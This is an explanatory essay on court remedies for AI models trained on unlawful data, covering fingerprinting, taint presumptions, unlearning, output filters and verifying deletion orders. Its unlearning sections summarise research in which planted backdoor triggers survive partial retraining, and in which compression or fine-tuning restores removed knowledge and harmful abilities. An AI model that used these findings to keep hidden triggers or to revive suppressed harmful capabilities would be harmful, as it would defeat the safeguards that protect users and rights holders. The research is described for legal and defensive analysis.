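A determined company can defeat many of these methods. A "fingerprint" is a distinctive response that identifies a model, whether it arose naturally or the developer planted it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Keeping fingerprints secret makes them harder to remove. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker who knew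 half of the planted fingerprints could train a model to stop producing them, but with the most robust designs, at least 70% or 80% of the fingerprints the attacker didn't know still worked.

Natural fingerprints have the opposite problem. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone with access to a model can find some and falsely claim to own it. A court should therefore have a neutral expert choose the questions and keep them secret until the test. Most of the tests also need the original model for comparison, so if Pellworth deletes its chatbot too early, identifying the derivatives may become impossible.

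### Should taint pass from one model to the next?

A developer's training records would be better evidence on most of these questions than any fingerprint. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that courts should make developers produce these records by presuming that models trained on a tainted model's output are also tainted.

They are worried about a company that trains one model on novels it had no right to copy, removes any recognizable passages from that model's output, and trains a second model on the rest. The second model may owe a great deal to the novels, but a novelist who sues will find nothing in its answers that resembles her book. Mukherjee and Chang compare their solution to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule in US criminal cases, which generally keeps out evidence that the police found through an illegal search. It would work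 as follows:

1. A court rules that the training of the first model infringed copyright and that fair use does not excuse it.
2. The plaintiff offers initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from the first, or from another tainted model.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer must prove that it probably is not.
4. If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy.

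A model would count as principally derived from a tainted model if its developer started with the tainted model's weights, merged them into another model, or used distillation to train it on the tainted model's outputs. It would also count if a "material portion" of its training data came from the tainted model. Pellworth's student model clearly qualifies. The successor, which got 2% of its training data from the tainted model, probably does not, unless that data gave it an important ability.

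The developer can rebut the presumption with records of every dataset, license and checkpoint that show a clean lineage. Alternatively, it can show that it removed the taint, either by retraining on lawful data or by using an unlearning method that independent experts have checked. US patent law similarly lets a court require a manufacturer to prove that it did not use a patented process, because outsiders usually can't see inside the factory.

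That comparison works well for Pellworth, which has its own logs, but badly for the bank, which bought a finished model and does not know how Pellworth trained it. Thousands of small companies fine-tune models they downloaded, and the presumption would require them to produce records that someone else holds or that no longer exist. The rule would be fairer if such companies only had to show what they added and where they got the model.

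A court could order a narrow remedy, such as disabling one tainted component. It could also order royalties, take the developer's profits from the infringement or, in exceptional cases, order destruction. Another option is a "head-start" injunction, which Mukherjee and Chang borrow from trade secret law. It would bar the model's use for as long as lawful development would have taken. If the rival would have needed 14 months to build its student model without Pellworth's answers, it could not use the student for 14 months. This would remove the rival's advantage without destroying the model, but developers replace their models so quickly that the student might be worth little by the time the ban ended.

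The proposal would change US law considerably. Copyright plaintiffs currently have to show that a product copies protected expression, and Mukherjee and Chang accept that courts have not traditionally condemned a product merely because making it involved an unlawful step. The English High Court rejected similar reasoning in *Getty*, even for the first model.

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) takes nearly the opposite view, suggesting that synthetic data could act as a "clean room" between disputed works and a new model. A developer would train one model on the works, have it generate data that resembled them as little as possible, and train the final model only on that data. In the paper's example, a flower-recognition model trained this way was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the original photos, and the paper concludes that the technique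 is not yet good enough. If it becomes good enough, Mukherjee and Chang could still regard as laundering what Achille, Kearns and colleagues regard as responsible engineering. Which it is should depend on what the final model learns from the works. Copyright does not protect facts or general style, so a model that learned only those has taken nothing the novelist owns.

The main objection to the presumption is that taint would spread without end. The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict rule of this kind could penalize valuable products that infringe nothing. Mukherjee and Chang say he would consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easily the owner could detect the infringement, and how much the final product contributed by comparison. They answer that nobody can apply those factors across several generations of models. They also emphasize that a developer can always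 rebut the presumption and that their rule applies only after a court has found infringement. A settlement would therefore not trigger the rule.

These limits control when taint begins but not where it stops. Suppose each new model takes 60% of its training text from the previous one and the rest from lawful sources. Every model depends heavily on its immediate parent, so every one is presumptively tainted. But the share of text that traces back to the first model falls quickly:

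| Generation | Share of text traceable to the first model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 8% |

By the tenth generation, the share is 0.6%, but the presumption still applies. The developer could escape it only by retraining or unlearning, even if no trace of the novels remained.

A court could solve this by measuring the share across the whole chain instead of one link at a time. With a 10% cutoff, the taint would end at the fifth generation. A company might then add generations to get below the cutoff, which takes little time if the models are small. The court could prevent that by applying the cutoff only to developers independent of the original wrongdoer.

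## Removing the effect of data without deleting the model

Instead of ordering deletion, a court could order a developer to retrain the model on lawful data or make it unlearn the unlawful data. It could also order the developer to remove one part of a model built from separate parts, or to filter the model's outputs without changing the model. The developer would keep a working model in every case, but the model might still contain the disputed data.

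### Retraining from scratch

To retrain its chatbot, Pellworth would remove the forum's messages from its training data, discard the weights and start a new training run from random weights. The messages could not affect the new weights, so computer scientists judge methods that need less computation by how closely the resulting model matches a retrained one.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, gave what is now the standard definition of exact unlearning. It compares two ways of producing a model:

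1. Train on all the data, then unlearn the disputed records.
2. Train on the data without those records.

Unlearning is exact if both ways have the same probability of producing any given model.

The definition uses probabilities because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two training runs give different models. Without the messages, Pellworth could have ended up with any of a range of chatbots. Exact unlearning means that the altered chatbot could be any of these, with the same odds as a chatbot trained from scratch without them. Even someone who examined all of its weights could not then tell whether Pellworth had unlearned the messages or had never used them.

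A court could reasonably order a company to retrain a model with 7 billion weights. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues trained one in three days on 512 chips (*FlexOlmo*, 2025). *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining as computationally intractable for large language models, but that is roughly right only for the largest ones.

Retraining removes the effect of data only if the company finds all the data it has to leave out. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, planted a hidden trigger in an image classifier by adding poisoned images to its training data. They then assumed a developer had found 10% of the poisoned images and retrained the classifier without those. The trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time.

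Finding the data can be difficult even when nobody has hidden it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that developers rarely organize training data by the person it concerns, and that it is often unclear where the search should stop. Ruth's diary might appear in full on the forum, in part in a newspaper article, and as a few lines quoted in another patient's reply.

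Achille and colleagues warn that a retrained model also behaves differently from the old one, sometimes enough to disrupt the systems built on it. The bank would have to fine-tune and test its version again, although it did nothing wrong.

### Training in parts

A company can reduce the retraining that later deletions require by planning for them before training. Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' answers by a vote. To remove a record, they retrained only the model that had learned from it. They also added the data in portions and saved checkpoints along the way, so that they could restart from the last checkpoint before the record was added.

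Suppose Pellworth trained its chatbot on 200 million documents for $100 million, and that cost rises in proportion to the number of documents. To remove Ruth's diary from a single large model, Pellworth would have to retrain the model on all the other documents, for nearly $100 million. If it had divided the documents evenly among 20 parts, it would retrain only one part on about 10 million documents, for $5 million.

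The saving shrinks as more people ask. If K people make requests at the same time, each about one document in a random part, the share of the data that Pellworth can expect to process again is about

1 − (19/20)^K

| Requests at once | Parts to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $5 million |
| 10 | 8.0 | $40 million |
| 20 | 12.8 | $64 million |
| 60 | 19.1 | $95 million |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit disappears at about three requests per part, which is 60 requests here. The forum's lawsuit would be even worse for Pellworth, because thousands of scattered messages would almost certainly affect every part. Pellworth could have put all the messages in one part and then dropped it with almost no work. But Achille and colleagues caution that a model trained on a single source tends to be weak at everything else. A court could also require this kind of training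 only for the successor, because the existing chatbot has already been trained.

Dividing the data lowers quality, because each model learns from fewer examples. With 20 parts, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks. On ImageNet, where a model sorts photos into 1,000 categories, they lost 19.45 points, even counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five guesses. In another test with ten parts, they started from a model already trained on other data and lost less than one point by the same measure. However, they had no quick way to remove data from that starting model.

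Shi and colleagues applied the idea to modern language models. They started with a model trained on public text, and each data owner separately trained an additional module. A component called a router selects which modules process each piece of text, and anyone running the model can remove a module without retraining the rest. A version with four modules averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. A model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 but needed about twice the computing power. When trained on half the data, using the same computing power as the modular version, it scored 46.3. In a larger version, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks.

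That design suits a publisher or a forum that supplies a large collection, but Ruth can't have her own module. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model with one billion weights in which the researchers can switch off any of about six million Wikipedia articles. All articles share one set of neurons (the model's small computing units), and each also uses 100 more, picked at random from a pool of 8,000. During training, facts found in only one article collect mainly in that article's 100 neurons, while widely repeated facts collect in the shared ones.

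When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article, the model lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in others. It closely matched a model retrained without the article. On four general benchmarks, it averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

This is the most promising result for requests from individuals, but the model is far smaller than a commercial chatbot, and a request has to match a source that the developer defined before training. The model's file also still contains what the model learned from an article after the developer switches that article off. The developer can permanently erase the article's neurons, but each neuron is shared with thousands of other articles. Erasing 80 articles this way would erase about 63% of the pool of neurons, along with much of what the model had learned from the rest of Wikipedia.

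Exact deletion is much easier in simpler models that depend on the data only through sums. For example, a company that stores a total and a count can remove one person from an average by subtraction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers on this principle, and subtraction matched full retraining in all 2,400 deletion requests they tried. However, the version that let them remove any training image was only 49% accurate on a standard ten-category test. A version built on an existing public model reached 98%, but they could not remove the data used to train that public model. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) also delete by subtraction, with an occasional full rebuild, in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, but none of these methods yet works for a large language model.

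### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning alters a finished model so that it resembles a retrained one. In the simplest method, the developer runs training in reverse on the disputed text, adjusting the weights to make that text less likely. Many methods also train on other text to protect the model's remaining abilities. Approximate unlearning is attractive because it takes little computing time. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) applied the simplest method to a model with 8 billion weights in about eight minutes on one consumer graphics card.

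Researchers often use three benchmarks to test unlearning. TOFU consists of questions about fictitious authors that a model has supposedly unlearned. MUSE tests whether a model can still reproduce news articles and books or answer questions about them. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. *PrivUn* (2026) criticizes all three for testing only what a model outputs, even though an attacker may also alter the model.

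In early tests, such alterations restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had removed. In 2024 Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the removed facts and recovered more than 88% of the lost knowledge, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), by Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, reports that Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 83% in 2025 just by quantizing models to 4 bits. This result is a concern for Pellworth, whose phone version is a compressed copy of its chatbot.

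Newer methods have not solved the problem. Khan and Sohel tried seven of them on TOFU. Three removed very little, leaving accuracy on the supposedly forgotten questions at around 60%. The other four worked until Khan and Sohel simulated 4-bit compression:

| Method | Accuracy on removed material | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% |
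| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% |

Compressing the model to 8 bits did not restore the removed material. Khan and Sohel designed a method that also prevented its return at 4 bits, where accuracy on that material was 4.4%. But accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to about 5%, so the model was no longer useful. Their results apply to models that keep the unlearning in a separate adapter. When they merged the adapter into the model before compressing it to 4 bits, the removed material did not return.

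Sadhu and colleagues explain that compression can undo unlearning because most unlearning methods spread tiny changes over billions of weights. In the model they studied, a typical change was about 0.000001, while the smallest step between 4-bit values was about 0.0008, so rounding to the nearest 4-bit value usually erased the change. Methods that survived compression usually had little effect to begin with. In a set of 94 experiments, they lowered accuracy on the removed material by an average of only 1.6 percentage points.

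One unlearning method changes about 3% of the weights and makes each change large enough to survive the rounding that compression involves. Compressing the model then lowered its accuracy on the removed material by another four points. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports better durability on the MUSE benchmark. After 4-bit compression, the model's score for reciting the removed books stayed below 1 out of 100, but its score for the removed news articles rose from about 1 to 6. Engineers can therefore probably keep compression from undoing the removal.

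Further training is a harder test of unlearning. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 on a TOFU task, yet some of the removed knowledge returned when the researchers retrained the model on the same material. Relearning alone proves little, because any model can learn a text from scratch, so the fair comparison is with a model that never saw the text. In a test on the Harry Potter books, Ghosal and colleagues reversed a standard unlearning method in fewer than ten training steps, while their own model relearned the books no faster than one trained without them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than several older methods but still does worse than retraining.

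The further training need not involve the removed material. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), researchers tried to remove harmful abilities from a model. After they trained it on 400 examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 40% of the time. They concluded that the method had suppressed the abilities without fully erasing them.

How much this fragility matters depends on who holds the weights. Only Pellworth can retrain its hosted chatbot, so a court could accept fragile unlearning if the company had to repeat its tests after every update. The bank could accidentally undo the unlearning during routine fine-tuning, and anyone could deliberately undo it in an open-weight model.

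### Filters, and the gap between removal and suppression

A filter doesn't change the model's weights. It checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks, for example, any that repeats a patient's message. Some filters also check the user's question. A developer can install a filter quickly and correct it later. In its dispute with the music publishers, Anthropic agreed to keep such filters. But a filter is separate from the model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. A filter can also conflict with an order to delete data, because Pellworth may have to keep the messages to recognize them.

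Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals: removal, which means that certain data has no effect on the model's weights, and suppression, which means that certain content does not appear in its outputs. A method that achieves one goal does not necessarily achieve the other.

Suppose Pellworth retrains its chatbot without anything written by or about Ruth. If a user then tells it that Ruth takes levodopa and asks what illness she has, the chatbot can still reveal her diagnosis by answering that she probably has Parkinson's disease, because it learned what levodopa treats from other patients and medical textbooks. Pellworth could prevent this only by also removing what the chatbot learned about levodopa, which would make it worse for every other patient.

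Ghosal and colleagues found the same effect. A model retrained without a particular Wikipedia article still got some facts right that appeared only in that article, presumably because it could work them out from related articles.

A model can also reproduce copyrighted characters without training on the owner's images. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data included people's own photos showing Mickey Mouse, and it can produce a recognizable Mickey without having learned from any of Disney's unlicensed images. If Disney won an order to retrain another model without its cartoons, the retrained model could still produce Mickey.

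A model can also stop showing the effect of data in its outputs while retaining what it learned from that data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that for any model, someone could build another that gives identical outputs to every input but still holds everything an earlier model had learned. In a practical demonstration, they edited the last layer of a classifier so that its hidden trigger worked less than 8% of the time, but the trigger remained in earlier layers and worked again after one to ten steps of further training.

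Both remedies still have some use despite this argument. Removing a text that appears nowhere else makes it very unlikely that a model will recite it at length, and a good filter stops most copying that users would otherwise see. But a court has to decide which remedy it wants before it can tell whether a company has complied.

### Matching the order to the legal aim

| Order | Stop infringing outputs | Protect a person's data | Remove an unfair advantage |
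|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the data | Partly, since similar outputs remain possible | Yes, but not against inferences | Mostly, but not past profits |
| Drop a separately trained part | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, if no other part used the data | Mostly, but not past profits |
| Approximate unlearning | Often, until someone alters the model | Doubtful | Little |
| Filter outputs | Usually the best choice for a hosted model | Only against disclosure | No |

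If a songwriter complains that a chatbot recites her lyrics, a filter can address that directly and within days. It will never be perfect, because no program can apply copyright's test of "substantial similarity" to every output, and a strict filter will block some lawful parodies. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges ask for reasonable efforts and look at how the company responds when the filter misses something. A filter would not satisfy an order that bans storing the songs, such as the Munich court's order against Suno.

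For personal data, the right order depends on the complaint. If Ruth objects that Pellworth used her diary without consent, a filter doesn't help, because the company would still be using the diary. She needs the model to be retrained without it, or a model built so that data can be removed. If she is mainly afraid that strangers will learn about her illness, a filter may help her more than retraining would. The EU's top court took a similar approach to search engines in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain results from users in the EU but did not require it to erase the underlying information.

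Even exact removal can expose the person whose record was deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an attack comparing small models from before and after a deletion could tell a deleted record from another in 89% to 98% of pairs. These models were unusually prone to leaks, but anyone who had kept Pellworth's old weights could try the same attack. A court could reduce the risk by requiring Pellworth to process many deletion requests together or to add random noise during training, though the noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

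An unfair advantage is the hardest to remove without deletion. The forum's messages may have made Pellworth's chatbot better at medical questions in general, and a filter that blocks copied passages leaves that improvement in place. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that a developer becomes fully liable for unlawful copying as soon as it copies the works. No later change to the model can remove that liability, they argue, even if its outputs exactly match those of a retrained model. Because the value of the works may remain in the weights, they think a court's order may sometimes have to cover the model itself.

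The paper's argument assumes that unlicensed training infringes copyright, a premise Judge Alsup rejected for Anthropic's training on books. The argument also shows less about remedies than it might seem to, because a court can order Pellworth to pay for past copying and separately decide what the company must do with the model from now on. But the paper is right that clean outputs are poor evidence that a company has given up what it gained.

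Retraining removes what the data added to the weights, but Pellworth would keep the customers it won in the meantime and the money they paid. To address those gains, a court would have to combine retraining with an award of profits or a temporary ban on the product. Milder orders may also deter companies less than deletion would.

In the forum's case, a judge could order a filter within days and give Pellworth a few months to train the successor without the messages. Pellworth would also have to check the text that the old chatbot wrote for the successor. It would then have to retire the old chatbot and pay the forum a share of the profits it made in the meantime.

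## Enforcing and verifying a deletion order

Suppose the judge in the forum's case decides that a filter is not enough and orders Pellworth to delete its chatbot, along with every checkpoint, backup and derivative, within 90 days. Pellworth could erase the main file in minutes, but it would spend most of the 90 days looking for other copies and could never be certain it had found them all.

### Finding and erasing the copies

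Pellworth should first stop making new copies. Large services automatically load weights onto extra servers when demand rises, and backup systems copy files on a schedule, so weights that an engineer deletes may be back the next day. The company can then use storage records, download logs and staff interviews to list the copies. It should also record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If an identical file turns up later, its hash will match. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

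The main US guidance on erasing data comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issued its current edition in September 2025. It describes erasure as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so erasure is a matter of degree. In the July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) set out three methods:

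- Clearing overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which defeats simple attempts at recovery.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but can leave the device usable.
- Destroying gives the same protection and ruins the device, for example by melting or burning it.

The final edition leaves most of the technical detail to other standards, according to NIST's announcement, but keeps its own guidance on destroying encryption keys.

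A deletion order should require at least purging, because clearing can miss data on modern drives. A drive may have 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but make only 900 available to the user, and it moves data around internally to reduce wear. Overwriting those 900 gigabytes may leave parts of a model in the rest. Some companies used to overwrite drives as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

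Pellworth probably keeps most of its weights in a cloud company's data centers, on drives that it can't physically access and that also hold other customers' files. Cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method there. If Pellworth encrypted the weights before storing them, it can destroy the key in a fraction of a second and make every copy encrypted with that key unreadable. This works even on backups that can't be deleted yet, which matters because many companies lock their backups for a fixed period to protect them from hackers.

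Cryptographic erasure fails if a copy of the key survives, or if Pellworth stored the weights before it turned encryption on. It also leaves decrypted copies intact. A server has to decrypt the weights to run them, and an engineer may have saved a decrypted file for an experiment.

| Copy | How to erase it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the memory of running servers | Turn the servers off | A server reloads the weights when it restarts |
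| Main files and cloud replicas | Destroy the encryption key | Someone backed up the key |
| Locked backups | Destroy the key, or wait for the lock to expire | Pellworth later restores an old backup and the model with it |
| Checkpoints from training | Destroy the key or purge the drives | Nobody recorded which experiments saved them |
| Copies on staff laptops | Purge or destroy the drives | An employee forgets a copy or hides it |
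| The bank's version | Ask the bank to erase it | The bank refuses |

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization already knows where its information is, and their guidance does not cover how to find it. For Pellworth, finding the information is the hardest step.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

Pellworth could secretly copy the weights to another disk and still give the judge all the same evidence of deletion. Shredded drives and complete logs show what happened to the copies Pellworth listed, but they cannot rule out an unlisted copy.

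A copy kept in violation of a deletion order would be easy to hide. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 140 gigabytes. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory card.

Computer scientists have found ways to prove narrower claims. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a "proof of secure erasure" for small devices. An inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then checks that the device can return it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can pass only by overwriting everything it held before. An inspector could in principle run this test on one of Pellworth's servers, but it would not show whether Pellworth had already copied the weights elsewhere.

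A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that can create an encryption key, use it internally and never release it. If Pellworth had kept the only key to its encrypted weights in one, a signed record from the device could show that the key had been erased. The judge would have to trust the manufacturer, and the record would not rule out copies of the weights that someone had already decrypted.

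Quantum physics allows a stronger proof. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a way to encrypt a message in quantum states, which nobody can copy perfectly. The holder can produce a certificate proving that they have given up the ability to read the message. The method does not help with Pellworth's weights, which are ordinary computer files that anyone with access can copy.

A judge may therefore do better to check whether Pellworth is still using the model. One employee can hide a file, but Pellworth can't secretly serve millions of customers with it, because that takes many servers and many people who would have to keep quiet. An expert could also test Pellworth's later products for signs that they were built from the chatbot. These checks would not catch an employee who kept the weights at home, but they would make it much harder for the company to keep profiting from them.

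### Sworn statements, audits and monitors

The FTC mostly relies on the company to confirm that it has complied. For example, its order against Everalbum required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the company had deleted the models. A company that violates an FTC administrative order can owe more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A false statement can also lead to criminal charges, which gives the person who signs it a strong reason to check that it is true.

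Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica shows the weakness of relying on certificates alone. After learning in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had received Facebook users' data, Facebook demanded certification that the data had been deleted, and the company provided it. In March 2018, Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data still existed. The certification was a private assurance without the legal force of an FTC order, but the FTC would find it just as hard to discover that a sworn statement was false.

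A detailed certificate is more useful. According to the data-erasure company Blancco, a certificate under the new NIST guidance should list each device's manufacturer, model and serial number, and the method and technique used to erase it. The guidance also distinguishes verification, which confirms that the erasing operation finished, from validation, which confirms that it worked on the specific data. An executive should sign the certificate, and so should the engineers who did the work, because they know about the experiments that never reached the official records.

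An independent auditor can check these claims against logs, purchase records and the drives themselves. Suppose Pellworth has 10,000 storage volumes and an auditor searches 300 chosen at random. If careless engineers left copies on 1% of the volumes, the probability of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If someone hid a single copy on one volume, the audit would have only a 3% chance of examining that volume, and even then encryption could disguise the copy. The audit would therefore be good at finding copies Pellworth had carelessly left behind but could easily miss one that an employee had deliberately hidden.

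Audits can still find things that a company would prefer not to report. In 2018, Uber and Waymo settled a lawsuit over stolen self-driving car technology and agreed to have an independent expert review Uber's software. In 2019, Uber disclosed that the expert had made adverse findings about some functions, which could force it to pay for a license or change its design.

A court-appointed monitor has a continuing role and can interview staff, attend the erasure, return at short notice and report problems to the judge. A monitor is well suited to cases where the company plans to train successor models, because it could still reuse an old checkpoint after the 90 days. But monitors are expensive, and companies resent them. In 2013, the judge who had found that Apple conspired to raise e-book prices appointed a monitor, and Apple spent more than a year fighting his fees and requests for interviews.

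| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | That a named person accepts legal responsibility for the claim | That the person knew about every copy |
| Independent audit | That the company followed its procedure, and often whether it left many copies | That no one hid a copy |
| Court-appointed monitor | Whether the company behaves consistently over months or years | What happened before the monitor arrived, except through records and interviews |
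| Proof of secure erasure | That one device no longer holds the file | That no other device does |
| Record of a destroyed key | That files readable only with that key are now useless | That nobody kept a decrypted copy |

For Pellworth, a detailed sworn certificate and one audit would probably be enough. A monitor makes more sense if the company has already misled the court, or if the model is so dangerous that even one surviving copy matters.

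### Who has to obey the order

Under Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, but only if they have actual notice of it. As Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930, a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large".

The cloud company that stores Pellworth's weights is not a party. Normally this doesn't matter, because Pellworth can tell it to delete them. If Pellworth disobeyed and the cloud company knowingly kept running the chatbot for it, the forum could argue that the two were acting together. In 2015 a New York judge accepted a similar argument against Cloudflare, which routes and protects web traffic. She held that an order against a copycat of the defunct music site Grooveshark also bound the company, because it had continued to serve the copycat after learning of the order.

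A model-sharing site has a better defense if it merely leaves up a file that a user posted. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered the review site Ripoff Report, which had declined to remove defamatory posts after a judge ordered their authors to do so. The appeals court held that doing nothing was not active participation. A site that hosts Pellworth's weights could rely on this decision, at least if it had not helped Pellworth evade the order.

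Copyright law provides another way to get the site to remove the model. A host can avoid paying damages for its users' infringement if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice. Ruth could send a notice claiming that the model contains her diary. Pellworth might send one as the owner of the weights, but copyright may not protect them, because a training program, rather than a person, set their values.

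The bank uses its version for its own purposes, so the order would not bind the bank merely because it knew about the case. The order could bind the bank if it agreed to hide a copy for Pellworth. Otherwise, the forum would have to make the bank a defendant and prove a claim against it. The judge could order Pellworth to use any contractual right to recall the bank's version, but Pellworth may have sold it without keeping such a right.

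Strangers who downloaded the weights before the lawsuit are the hardest to reach with a deletion order. They have no connection to Pellworth, and most will never hear of the order. The forum could sue them separately, but it would have to identify them and show that they had done something unlawful themselves.

### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

In April 2024 Microsoft published a model called WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and soon deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model and shared it again, according to *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft had also released the model under the Apache license, which it could not revoke, so anyone with a copy could still legally use, change and redistribute it.

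Meta had a stronger legal position with its first Llama model in 2023, because it had given the weights only to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice over a tool for downloading them. But the weights kept circulating on a file-sharing network where users download directly from one another, so there was no central host to take offline.

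Takedowns still do some good. Many people who would use a model from a well-known site won't search for it elsewhere, and a business is unlikely to build a product on weights its lawyers know were leaked. Sites can also block new uploads whose hashes match the deleted files, although anyone can get around this by slightly changing the weights. A takedown after public release probably comes too late to keep a dangerous model from a determined attacker.

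Gagnon and colleagues propose licenses that a developer can change later. The developer could require users to install a newer version, ban a particular use or revoke the license. It would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to comply (30 days in one example). Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the notice.

The proposal would let the developer sue a stranger who ignored the notice, even though that person's use had been lawful before. That could work well for businesses, which often scan their software for license problems. It would not locate private copies, and Gagnon and colleagues accept that changing the license files alone is unlikely to reach every downstream user. It also can't help with models already released under ordinary open-source licenses.

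### Copies in other countries

A US court with power over Pellworth can order it to erase its files on servers in Ireland or Singapore, because the order is directed at the company. Pellworth can't safely avoid the order by giving the model to a foreign affiliate. In 2014 a federal appeals court held the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd in contempt for handing its campaign, with ships and equipment, to foreign affiliates that were likely to ignore a court order requiring the group to keep its distance from Japanese whaling ships.

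Courts disagree about how far their orders should extend to independent companies overseas. In *Google v. Equustek*, a Canadian technology company accused a distributor of selling its products as the distributor's own and stealing its trade secrets. The distributor ignored several court orders and continued selling online from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of the distributor's pages, but only from its Canadian search results. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove the distributor's websites from its results worldwide, although Google had done nothing wrong. The court reasoned that the distributor could otherwise keep selling to customers outside Canada.

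Google then asked a federal court in California to block enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. The judge agreed, because US law protects websites from liability for content that others create. The Canadian courts left their order in place.

The French privacy regulator fined Google €100,000 for refusing to apply Europe's "right to be forgotten" to its search results in every country. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's top court ruled that Google had to remove the results only across the EU, partly because other countries balance privacy and access to information differently. The court did not forbid global orders, so a national authority may still issue one after weighing the competing rights.

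These cases concern search results, which Google can hide in one country and show in another. But if Pellworth erases its last copy of the model, customers everywhere lose it, including those in countries where both the training and the chatbot were lawful. A court worried about this could apply the reasoning in *CNIL* and order Pellworth to erase its copies in one territory and block users there. It could instead apply the reasoning in *Equustek* and order worldwide deletion if anything less would let the harm continue.

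*Equustek* gives a plaintiff the stronger argument when the model itself is dangerous, because an attacker can use a copy from anywhere. *CNIL* is the better guide when countries disagree about whether the training was lawful. Japan's copyright law, for instance, permits a lot of AI training without the owner's consent. A Japanese company running Pellworth's model could tell a Japanese court that it had broken no law, and that court might not help enforce the deletion order.

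### What happens if the company disobeys

A federal judge can hold a company in civil contempt if clear and convincing evidence shows that it disobeyed a specific order and failed to take all reasonable steps to comply. Pellworth could therefore be in contempt if it skipped an obvious search of its backups, but not just because a stranger still had a copy. The judge could impose a daily fine that stopped when Pellworth complied, or make it compensate the forum. If Pellworth had sold a copy it could not get back, a daily fine could not make it comply, and the judge might have to turn to compensation or criminal contempt.

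A company could also obey the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. The leading US case on this is now Apple's dispute over payment links with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. A judge's 2021 injunction barred Apple from prohibiting in-app buttons or links to outside payment options. When the injunction took effect in January 2024, Apple charged a 27% commission on purchases through the links, compared with its usual 30%. Processing the payments themselves would have cost developers more than the three percentage points they saved. The judge found no evidence that any developer had taken the offer.

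Apple had filed a compliance notice that the judge found misleading. She heard 12 witnesses over nine days and ordered Apple to produce internal documents, which showed that it had calculated how to make the links unattractive. A judge who doubted Pellworth's certificate could similarly demand its engineers' messages.

The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and banned any commission on outside purchases. That December, the appeals court upheld the contempt finding but rejected the total ban. According to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026), the judge must now choose between a sanction that Apple can end by complying and a properly tailored change to the injunction.

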